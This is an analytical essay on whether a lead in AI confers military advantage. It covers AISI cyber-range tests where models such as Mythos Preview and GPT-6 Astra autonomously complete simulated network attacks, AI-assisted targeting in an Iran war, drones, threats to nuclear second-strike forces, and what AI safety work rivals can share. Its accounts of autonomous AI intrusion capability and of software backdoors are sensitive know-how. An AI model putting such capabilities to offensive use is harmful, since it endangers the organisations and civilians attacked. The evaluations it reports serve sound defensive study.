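Britain's AISI has produced some of the best public evidence on how far AI can carry out a cyberattack by itself. It built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, and later used it to compare Chinese and American models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

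In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the network in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. But the newer version also finished a second network, focused on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did much better than that trend, though only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

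These networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no defenders, the models started with access to the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and expelling the intruder at each of the 32 steps, even an intruder that never made a mistake would finish only 19% of the time (0.95³²). With a 10% chance at each step, it would finish about 3% of the time.

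A low success rate would be less of a problem for criminals than for a government. With a 19% chance of success each time, a gang that tries ten companies has an 88% chance of getting into at least one. But a state that needs to stop a particular railway isn't helped by getting into some other company.

AISI then built a harder network, called Zero Energy, with automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) announced that two models had. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all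 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model only a few months older than GPT-6 Astra, failed every time. A lead of a few months can therefore mean having a model that reliably completes a task the older model always fails.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, and a mistake in the set-up gave them more access than intended. No human or AI team responded to the intrusion. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said that Zero Energy might be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn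 of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Results on real products are more mixed. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra goals to achieve against current commercial software and hardware that contained no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a large improvement over an earlier model on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any "elite" challenges.

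OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes two ways for a model to reach "Critical", the company's highest level for cyber capabilities. One is to produce working attacks, without human help, on previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. Zero Energy is closer to the second, and Irregular's result is a reason to doubt that Astra fully meets the first. Military networks, especially nuclear command systems, are presumably among the harder targets.

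### From a break-in to a military advantage

A state that breaks into a network still has to gain something from it. Weisiger pointed out in November 2025 that cyberattacks had never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use all its capabilities. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians, but engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating equipment manually. An attack on the satellite company Viasat disabled tens of thousands of modems as Russia invaded in February 2022, but Russia still failed to take Kyiv.

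Weisiger adds that operators can keep critical systems physically separate from the internet, and that even a very capable AI would have no reliable way to reach them. Stuxnet did reach isolated computers at Natanz, but only through a long and elaborate operation.

He wrote before Mythos Preview or Astra existed, and the past record partly reflects a shortage of skilled hackers, which such models could relieve. Help Net Security puts the median cost of a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra at $168, so a thousand runs would cost less than a missile. But cheaper attacks don't necessarily do more damage. According to Computer Weekly, states hostile to Britain were linked to 200 attacks on its critical infrastructure in the first five months of 2026, and none of them disabled the country.

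But state A needs only a few days of confusion to delay its rival's trains while its troops land on an island. The record is therefore strong evidence against a cyber weapon that leaves an enemy helpless, but much weaker evidence against A's plan. A would still need to be inside the network on the day its troops were ready, without having revealed the attack by testing it. Even then, the rival might be able to run the railway well enough with telephones and paper.

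### Drones and the front in Ukraine

Most documented uses of AI on the battlefield in Ukraine are narrow. Software picks out vehicles in drone footage, and some drones can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would use fewer than two drones for each hit instead of nearly seven.

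Figures like these usually come from drone makers and the units that fly the drones, and there are few independent tests. Even if the figures are right, a better hit rate is only a tactical gain. Russia has developed similar guidance, and from 2023 to 2025 neither army achieved a decisive breakthrough with its drones.

Garfinkel and Dafoe offer a possible explanation with a second model, in which one side attacks across a front. The defender has to cover every point where the attacker might strike, while the attacker can choose where to concentrate. Suppose there are ten such points, no more than one unit of force can usefully fight at any of them, and an attacker loses twice as much force as it destroys.

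If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point, where it meets only a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 units get through. If each side has two, 1.2 get through. With four each, only 0.8 get through, and with five each, none do. A defender with five units can hold off an attacker of any size, because extra attackers have nowhere to fight.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defence against drone swarms may follow the same pattern. If AI lets armies control many more drones, the swarms could help attackers at first and later make a front almost impossible to cross. The war in Ukraine looks closer to the later stage, because drones watch much of the front and make large troop movements very dangerous. Weisiger similarly expects AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to take. A lead in drones would then be most useful against a country with too few drones to cover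 its border.

### Faster targeting in the Iran war

The gap in military AI was probably much wider in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. Anthropic's Claude was built into it. According to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), unnamed sources told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of targets, located them and ranked them by importance. One source said the system had turned weeks of planning into almost immediate decisions. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* adds that Palantir's system recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for strikes.

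Most claims about how much this helped come from people who run or sell such systems. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* quotes a spokesman for the American command in the region as saying AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели* repeats a claim that about 20 people could now do in hours the work that had taken 2,000 analysts weeks. That comparison probably comes from a Georgetown University study of an army unit that used Maven before the war.

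The military's behaviour may be better evidence. Hours before the bombing began, President Trump barred government agencies from using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to remove it, yet commanders went on using Claude. They had a political reason to stop, so they presumably found it useful, though they may also have kept it because replacing software during a war is difficult.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The number of targets hit also depended on how many aircraft and missiles the attackers had, so it does not show what AI contributed.

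Nine months later, the United States had not won a conclusive victory. Khamenei's son led Iran, which was still attacking American forces and had almost closed the Strait of Hormuz to oil tankers. In July the American commander reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". An army that strikes faster finishes its target list sooner, but the enemy may still refuse to give in.

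The United States would have been far stronger than Iran without any AI, so we can't tell from the war how much an AI lead would matter between equals. But if an AI lead were enough to win wars, Iran should have been one of the easier countries to defeat. Speed might matter more against China, for example if it let one side destroy aircraft on the ground before they could disperse, but China has better air defences than Iran and AI of its own.

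Fast targeting can also produce errors quickly. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count. According to preliminary Pentagon findings reported by Money.bg, the cause was outdated coordinates, but the Pentagon has not published the results of its investigation, so AI's role remains unclear. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the strike as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

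If 20 people did check 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleeping, each target would have received, on average, less than half an hour of one person's time. Planners had chosen many targets before the war, so the actual time per target may have been longer. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the most important thing is whether anyone checks the answer afterwards.

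The little independent evidence on whether Maven makes strikes more accurate is discouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced the system in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. The military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so the analysis cannot show that AI caused the harm. It also doesn't measure whether the strikes achieved their military aims.

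A weaker state can try to use the leader's AI tools. Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked user had tried to use Claude to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. The leader's advantage in military planning therefore depends partly on how well its companies keep adversaries from using their products.

### How long an opening lasts

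As long as the leader stays ahead, its new models can find more flaws in a rival's networks to replace those the rival repairs. Suppose they find ten usable flaws a month, and each stays open for five months because the rival's own models take four months to find it and the rival takes another month to repair it. The leader then has about 50 to choose from at any time. If the rival cuts its repair time to a few days, the leader still has a little over 40. If the rival instead gets equally good models at the same time as the leader but still takes a month to make repairs, the leader has about 10.

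The supply of undiscovered flaws may run out. A government could check this by having each new model search software that the previous one had already searched. If each model finds far fewer serious flaws than the last, defenders are clearing the backlog, and being ahead will matter less. If it finds just as many, because it can detect subtler flaws or because programmers keep adding new ones, the leader's advantage could last as long as its lead.

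Horowitz argues that demanding innovations spread slowly. If he is right, a lead in AI is more likely to last in conventional war when the leader uses it to build things its rival can't build quickly.

Exploiting a vulnerability also tends to get it fixed, because the victim learns what to repair. A state with a few good ways into a rival's networks has reason to save them for a crisis over something it badly wants, so years without a serious attack are weak evidence that the rival is safe.

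## Whether an AI lead could defeat nuclear retaliation

A state with vulnerable networks and an outdated army may still have nuclear weapons. If enough of them would survive an attack, no rival can safely invade that state or overthrow its government, however large the rival's lead in AI. But if AI could remove the threat of retaliation, the leading state could threaten the other's survival. This question therefore matters more than drones or railway software.

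Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues uses North Korea to show how well nuclear weapons protect a country. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States, a tiny economy and far fewer warheads. Yet the United States has failed to make it give up its weapons and can't invade without risking the loss of whole cities.

Nuclear weapons protect a state's minor interests less well than its vital ones. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. State A might therefore still use its cyber advantage to seize an island from a nuclear-armed rival, if the rival cared too little about the island to risk its own cities. Marching on the rival's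 capital would be far more dangerous.

### What retaliation depends on

Second-strike capability requires weapons that survive a nuclear attack and someone who can still order their use. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, wrote about AI's effect on this capability in Foreign Affairs in 2025. In an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, they said that countries protect their weapons in different ways. The United States spreads its weapons among submarines, bombers and underground silos. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also use road-mobile launchers, which are large trucks that move missiles between hiding places.

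Missile silos have become much easier to destroy. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, estimates that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. Most of this improvement came from better navigation and guidance. If an attacker aims two of the 2017 warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead's success is independent, only two silos survive on average. A state can still fire its silo-based missiles before the attacker's warheads arrive, but only if it detects the attack and decides to launch within minutes.

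AI could help an attacker most by finding nuclear weapons that depend on staying hidden. It might also help the attacker disrupt the enemy's command network or shoot down missiles that survive a first strike.

### Finding mobile launchers

The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. AI could search them much faster, and it could learn to recognize launchers from the many pictures of them in China's military parades.

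A mobile missile launcher can move while a weapon is on its way. At 30 km/h, it could be anywhere within an area of about 79 square kilometres after ten minutes, compared with about 3 square kilometres after two. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) estimates that if warheads took ten minutes to arrive, an attacker would need three of the US Navy's 475-kiloton warheads for each launcher, or five of its 100-kiloton ones. From close range, one or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles would be enough, and conventional weapons might work from closer still. But the attacker would have to station these weapons near the launchers, where the defender would probably notice them, and would have only minutes in which to strike.

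The defender can cheaply make the search harder. Doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could be in. Crews can also hide under nets or in tunnels, move at night or under cloud, and send out decoys. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald 2023) argues that scholars vastly underestimate the difficulty of tracking because they assume that states will operate their launchers badly. MacDonald's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Hide and Seek*, finds that cheap countermeasures work against radar satellites. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) also doubted that American radar satellites could keep track of China's DF-31 missiles, but he did not think the missiles' survival was guaranteed, because the American arsenal was so large.

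AI might learn to tell a decoy from a real launcher. Experts disagreed about this at workshops RAND held in 2017. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, thought AI could track an enemy's launchers. Another, which included a prominent expert on AI that generates convincing fakes, thought states could fool the trackers. An attacker can't know in advance whether it has seen through every trick, because the defender can save its best ones for a crisis.

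### Finding submarines

Submarines are hard to find because radar barely penetrates seawater, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another. AI might help by combining faint clues from sonar, surface wakes, and the disturbance a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes finding submarines with large fleets of radar and laser satellites, then following them with underwater drones. Pimpale thinks lasers could detect a submarine 200 metres down in clear weather. This seems optimistic, since lasers that map the seabed from aircraft usually reach only tens of metres.

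The drones would also have trouble hunting submarines. According to Winter-Levy, most have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. A defender could confuse them by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines in waters that its own navy guards. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that the great powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies can't reach them.

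Lieber and Press report that, for periods of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy thinks the United States was still never able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal in one strike.

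This history is a poor guide to how vulnerable American submarines are, because they are quieter and sail straight into open ocean. In their reply, *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) object that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid reason to think the American submarine force was in danger. A Chinese lead in AI might therefore threaten America's deterrent less than an American lead would threaten China's.

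### Disrupting command and warning

A state that can't detect an attack or send orders may be unable to retaliate, even if some of its weapons survive. The United States controls its nuclear weapons through more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars and command posts, and some of them probably have flaws that a capable AI could find. AISI's recent results make this more plausible than it was in 2017, but nuclear command systems are probably much better protected than the networks AISI built.

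An attacker can't test its malware on a rival's real nuclear command network, because an intrusion could look like the start of a nuclear attack. It would have to test on a copy, but it knows little about the network it would be copying. Defenders can isolate important computers from outside networks, use several kinds of software and keep some non-digital equipment. A successful cyberattack would probably only delay retaliation, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before the delay ended.

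Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for their captains if Britain is destroyed. According to Geist and Lohn, the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic system for launching its surviving missiles, but apparently chose Perimetr, which passed authority to commanders in the field and always left the final decision to a person.

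### Shooting down the missiles that survive

Missile defence could make a first strike more tempting, because the attacker would not have to destroy every weapon on the ground. But defending a whole country against Russia or China could mean tracking hundreds of missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound and destroying them within 30 minutes. The side firing the missiles can add decoys, which usually cost less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says that a system the United States was considering might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

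Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build, so the country leading in AI could afford tens of thousands of interceptors in space. In his example, a missile costs $1 million, and the cost of the interceptor that stops it falls from $10 million to $100,000, which is a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the missile's owner could still add cheap decoys.

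Even a tenfold reduction in costs may be hard to achieve. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend about half to two-thirds of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting production and launch costs by at least two-thirds. He expects savings there, because those costs include engineers' pay and expensive components, but the companies would still have to buy materials and build the hardware.

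A state facing a very good missile shield could also use weapons that avoid it, such as missiles that manoeuvre in flight, nuclear torpedoes launched towards ports or small bombs smuggled across a border. The shield's thousands of interceptors would take years to build and launch, which would give that state time to prepare.

### Why destroying 95% may not be enough

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers, each with one warhead, and an attacker finds and destroys each launcher with probability 0.95. On average, five launchers survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

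| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Missile defence could raise these chances. If the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 single-missile launchers, and an 80% chance of shooting down each missile fired by the survivors, each launcher has a 1% chance of getting a warhead through. The chance that no warhead gets through is then 37%. But if the state under attack sees the strike coming and fires all 100 missiles before it lands, about 20 get through.

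In practice, the outcomes would not be independent, because the attacker would use the same satellites, software and communications against every launcher. In an extreme case, the attack has a 95% chance of destroying every launcher and otherwise destroys none. Five launchers still survive on average, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6% to 95%. An attacker might come close to this case by breaking into the network that reports every launcher's position, so a single breakthrough could make a perfect strike far more likely than the table suggests.

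A shared failure, one that affects every strike at once, would limit the attacker just as severely. Suppose the attacker has a 99.9% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, but there is a 10% chance that a new kind of decoy defeats the whole system and all 100 survive. That possibility lowers the chance that no launcher survives from 90% to 81%, and even perfect aim could not raise it above 90%.

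Fearon points out that a disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. The strike would also have to work against every kind of nuclear force, including submarines and silos. If the attacker had a 95% chance of completely destroying each of three kinds, and these chances were independent, it would still face a 14% chance of retaliation. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

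Some strategists think an imperfect strike could still be useful, because losing two cities is better than losing 20. Limiting damage in this way has long been American policy. Many academics reply that no sane leader would accept the loss of even a few cities. In Fearon's auction, however, a state that expects to lose less can credibly accept more risk. An AI lead that reduced the expected damage might therefore give the leading state more influence in a crisis, even if it never made a first strike attractive.

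A sudden improvement in AI would be the hardest to counter. A rival can see new radar satellites going up, but it may not notice that the leader has become much better at analysing the images it already collects. The leader might then briefly be able to find most of the rival's weapons. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to locate all of China's nuclear weapons. Acting on its output could mean launching hundreds of nuclear weapons on the basis of a system that nobody had been able to test.

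### When a state fears losing its deterrent

The weaker state can't be sure the leader will hold back. Geist and Lohn suggest that a tracking system that nearly works could be more dangerous than one that fully works. One possible reason is that a state whose weapons are only partly exposed could still gain by using them before it loses them.

A state that fears a rival's AI could defeat its nuclear retaliation can build more weapons, spread them out, make its mobile launchers faster, or let local commanders fire without orders from the capital. Some of these steps increase the risk of an accidental launch. For example, if each person able to launch has a 0.1% chance per year of doing so by mistake, giving 20 commanders that power raises the chance of at least one mistaken launch to about 2% a year.

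A frightened state may also plan to launch as soon as it detects an attack, which makes false alarms more dangerous. In 1983, Soviet early-warning equipment reported American missiles that did not exist. Geist and Lohn think AI could make such errors rarer, but an enemy might believe it could fool the AI and attack unnoticed. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but an official who trusts a mistaken AI warning could still decide to launch.

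Russia provides the clearest evidence that states respond to threats to their deterrents. In November 2015, Russian television showed a plan for a nuclear-powered underwater drone, now called Poseidon, that could carry a large warhead to the American coast. In March 2018, President Putin presented it and other new weapons as a response to American missile defences and to America's withdrawal from the treaty that had limited them. Geist and Lohn infer that fears for Russia's mobile launchers helped persuade its leaders to invest again in large silo-based missiles. Russia would probably have to launch these missiles during an attack or lose them.

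China has been expanding its arsenal quickly. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) said that China was on course to grow its arsenal from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. Fear of a disarming strike could explain this, but so could a wish for more influence in a crisis over Taiwan. In May 2025, China and Russia jointly criticised America's planned Golden Dome missile shield as destabilising.

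These statements are about missile defence, and both countries began their programmes before today's AI models existed. Geist and Lohn wrote in 2018 that Russia and China appeared to believe the United States was trying to use AI to threaten their nuclear forces, but this was Geist and Lohn's interpretation. Any claim that AI has already caused a nuclear build-up is also an inference.

The United States would find it hard to calm such fears even if it had no intention of attacking Russia or China, because it wants to be able to find the launchers of smaller nuclear powers such as North Korea. Lieber and Press expect these smaller powers to have the most trouble protecting their weapons. Russia and China can see that better versions of the same satellites and software might one day find their launchers too.

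## What can be shared or checked without strengthening a rival

A government has little reason to show a rival where it hides its missile launchers, but it may have good reason to explain how to prevent an AI accident that could hurt them both. Officials deciding what to share already have some general rules. Bucknall and colleagues describe guidance for researchers on checking foreign partners against sanctions lists, looking for military links and consulting lists of controlled goods. But few of these rules deal with the features of a particular technology, so they do little to help an official judge whether a method of testing AI models is safer to share than the results.

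### How sharing safety work can backfire

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in cooperating with a rival on AI safety. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, or it might help the rival more than the state that shares it. It might also expose secrets about other sensitive technologies, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

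Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a good example of capability spillover, in which safety research also makes AI systems more capable. People repeatedly choose the better of two answers from a model. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the original model until its answers score well. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced an earlier version in 2017 to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down, and tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. Developers later applied the method to language models, which made them much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

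The damage from sharing a safety method that also makes models more capable depends on what the rival already knows. Good instructions for RLHF could have saved a rival a lot of work in 2021, but every serious developer uses some version of it now. Even if a method improves both sides' models equally, a government that fears more capable AI in anyone's hands may not want the research done at all.

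Sharing tests for weapons-related abilities carries a different risk. To find out whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, testers need questions about the steps that defeat most people, and experts who know the answers. According to a footnote in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Anthropic announced in November 2024 that it had put a Claude model in a Top Secret environment, where the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, could help assess the risks. The agency could hardly have given China the same test, because a weapons programme could learn from the questions alone which problems the experts consider important.

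### Which safety research is easiest to share

Bucknall and colleagues apply the four risks to four areas of research and find two of them easier to share than the others.

| Area | What rivals might work on | Main danger | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification mechanisms | Ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much compute went into training it | Inspectors learn about hardware and security, or a partner hides a backdoor | Easier |
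| Protocols | Common procedures and standards, such as rules for reporting incidents | States shape the standards to favour their own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers and software for safety research | A partner uses them to build more capable or harmful AI | Harder |
| Evaluations | Ways to measure what models can do and how safely they behave | Tests reveal secrets or ways to get more out of a model | Harder |

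Verification carries relatively little risk of strengthening a rival because it mostly confirms something the developer already knows. If a company proves that it used a certain amount of compute to train a model, nobody learns how to train a better one. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited what countries could learn. Its members flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, but only with sensors of a resolution agreed in advance, and the host could inspect each aircraft before it took off.

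Some kinds of verification reveal more than others. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, can uncover properties that nobody knew the system had. Engineers who design a check that runs on a chip may need to know a lot about the chip. A partner could also leave a flaw in the checking software and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws in it.

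Protocols are safe to work on because they mostly record what both sides already know. Two governments can agree on what counts as an AI incident, or how soon a company must report one, without discussing how any model works. They could even agree on standards for protecting model weights while keeping their own defences secret, as countries already do with encryption standards. The drawback is that countries can misuse standards politically. Bucknall and colleagues say that China has made foreign companies follow international standards that Chinese firms and officials had pushed through, but they consider such misuse exceptional.

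Infrastructure is harder to share because it has so many uses. The same cluster of chips can run a safety experiment or train a hacking tool. Bucknall and colleagues think a partner would have trouble gaining a large advantage on shared computers without anyone noticing, but it might still damage or misuse them. Some software is much less risky to share. For example, AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot are general tools for running tests and reveal little about anyone's secrets.

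Evaluations vary even more in how much sharing them would help a rival. Testers have to draw out a model's best performance, since a model that seems harmless may be much more capable with the right instructions. Telling earlier language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks. A rival that learns a new technique of this kind gets a better model with almost no extra work, and a test of dangerous abilities gives it a score to aim for. Sharing tests for false or biased answers carries much less risk. Rivals could also benefit from cooperating on tests in many languages, which require speakers from many countries.

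These are expert judgements about risk, and Bucknall and colleagues do not try to compare the benefits. Protocols are safe to share partly because they transfer so little, and a common definition of an incident will not by itself prevent one. The favourable judgement on verification is about research, and writing verification software with a rival is much less risky than letting the rival's inspectors use it inside a data centre.

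### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice with permissive action links. These locks stop a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters a code, so a thief or rogue officer without the code can't use it. In 1960, members of Congress visiting Europe found allied aircraft armed with American nuclear weapons and guarded by a lone American sentry. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962.

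American officials wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described the idea in a public speech that December. Soviet engineers needed only a basic description to build such simple devices.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding compares this success with later American dealings with China, Pakistan and Russia. He argues that a leading state may fail to help a rival even when it wants the rival's weapons to be safer. Whether it helps depends partly on how much the safety technology relies on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working together. The leader can share a simple technology just by explaining the idea, but a complex one requires the two countries' engineers to work together closely, and any of their conversations might reveal something about the weapons. This collaboration is more likely to succeed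 if the engineers already know and trust one another.

In the early 1990s China asked the United States for help with permissive action links, the locks on nuclear warheads. The Clinton administration refused because American engineers by then built the locks deep into the warhead, and it feared that explaining them would reveal too much about American weapons. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear sites but did not give it American warhead locks. Pakistani officials feared that such locks might hide a switch that would let the United States disable their weapons.

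Cooperation with Russia went further. American and Soviet scientists got to know one another during the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian laboratories worked together to protect plutonium and enriched uranium from theft.

Contacts with China were weaker and more one-sided. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that the United States was ahead in every field of nuclear cooperation, while China was a latecomer and eager to learn. American weapons laboratories ended their programme with Chinese ones in the late 1990s amid accusations of Chinese spying. The two governments later opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing. But strategic competition has derailed official engagement, according to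 NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks. NTI and two Chinese organisations still brought experts from both countries together at the centre in July 2026.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) discusses the Soviet precedent and argues that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer out of self-interest. It adds that experts who meet now may find it easier to cooperate later. Some lessons about AI are as easy to explain as an early lock on a nuclear weapon. For example, advising a rival not to let a model edit the record of its own actions could prevent an accident without revealing how to build a better model.

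But a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, whereas RLHF made language models much more useful. Many AI safety methods change the model itself, so explaining them in detail may be more like explaining the later locks. AI also changes much faster than warheads, so advice about one generation of models may not work for the next. Companies hold most of the knowledge and may not want to give it to foreign competitors. RAND therefore suggests that it may be safer to discuss risk management and incident reporting than to give technical help.

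The United States gave up very little by explaining the locks, so it did not need to check whether the Soviet Union installed them. But in an agreement to limit AI, each side would give up something valuable and would want proof that the other had done the same.

### When inspection reveals too much or too little

A state could prove that it was keeping an arms control agreement by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states usually refuse because of the transparency-security trade-off. Inspectors who can see whether a base contains banned weapons may also see how to attack it. An agreement works only if inspections reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

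Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much inspection an agreement needs. Leaving out the model's small discount for delay, a state has no reason to arm secretly if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects it if it has not yet succeeded. S is the most the state can gain from keeping the agreement, G is what it would gain from succeeding, and k is the cost of trying. The left side includes λ because success also reveals the programme and ends the agreement.

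Suppose λ is 0.2, S is 2 and k is 0.2. The other side must then be able to detect at least 25% of violations if success would be worth 5, and at least 75% if it would be worth 9. Suppose also that any inspections good enough to detect more than half of violations would show the inspecting state how to launch a successful attack. An agreement is then possible when success is worth 5 but impossible when it is worth 9. The more decisive governments think an AI lead would be, the more intrusive the inspections would have to be.

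Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. Inspections of that office or his palaces could have shown these opponents how to reach him, and the CIA had already infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

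States have had more success limiting arms when they could monitor each other from outside. The naval treaties between the world wars limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which the British navy's political head feared would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard".

The United States and the Soviet Union limited inspections in their 1987 treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and place, but then decided they could not accept Soviet inspectors in so many American factories. They later proposed inspecting only one missile factory, using a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. The Soviet Union could have hidden some violations,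 but the United States thought it would detect enough of them.

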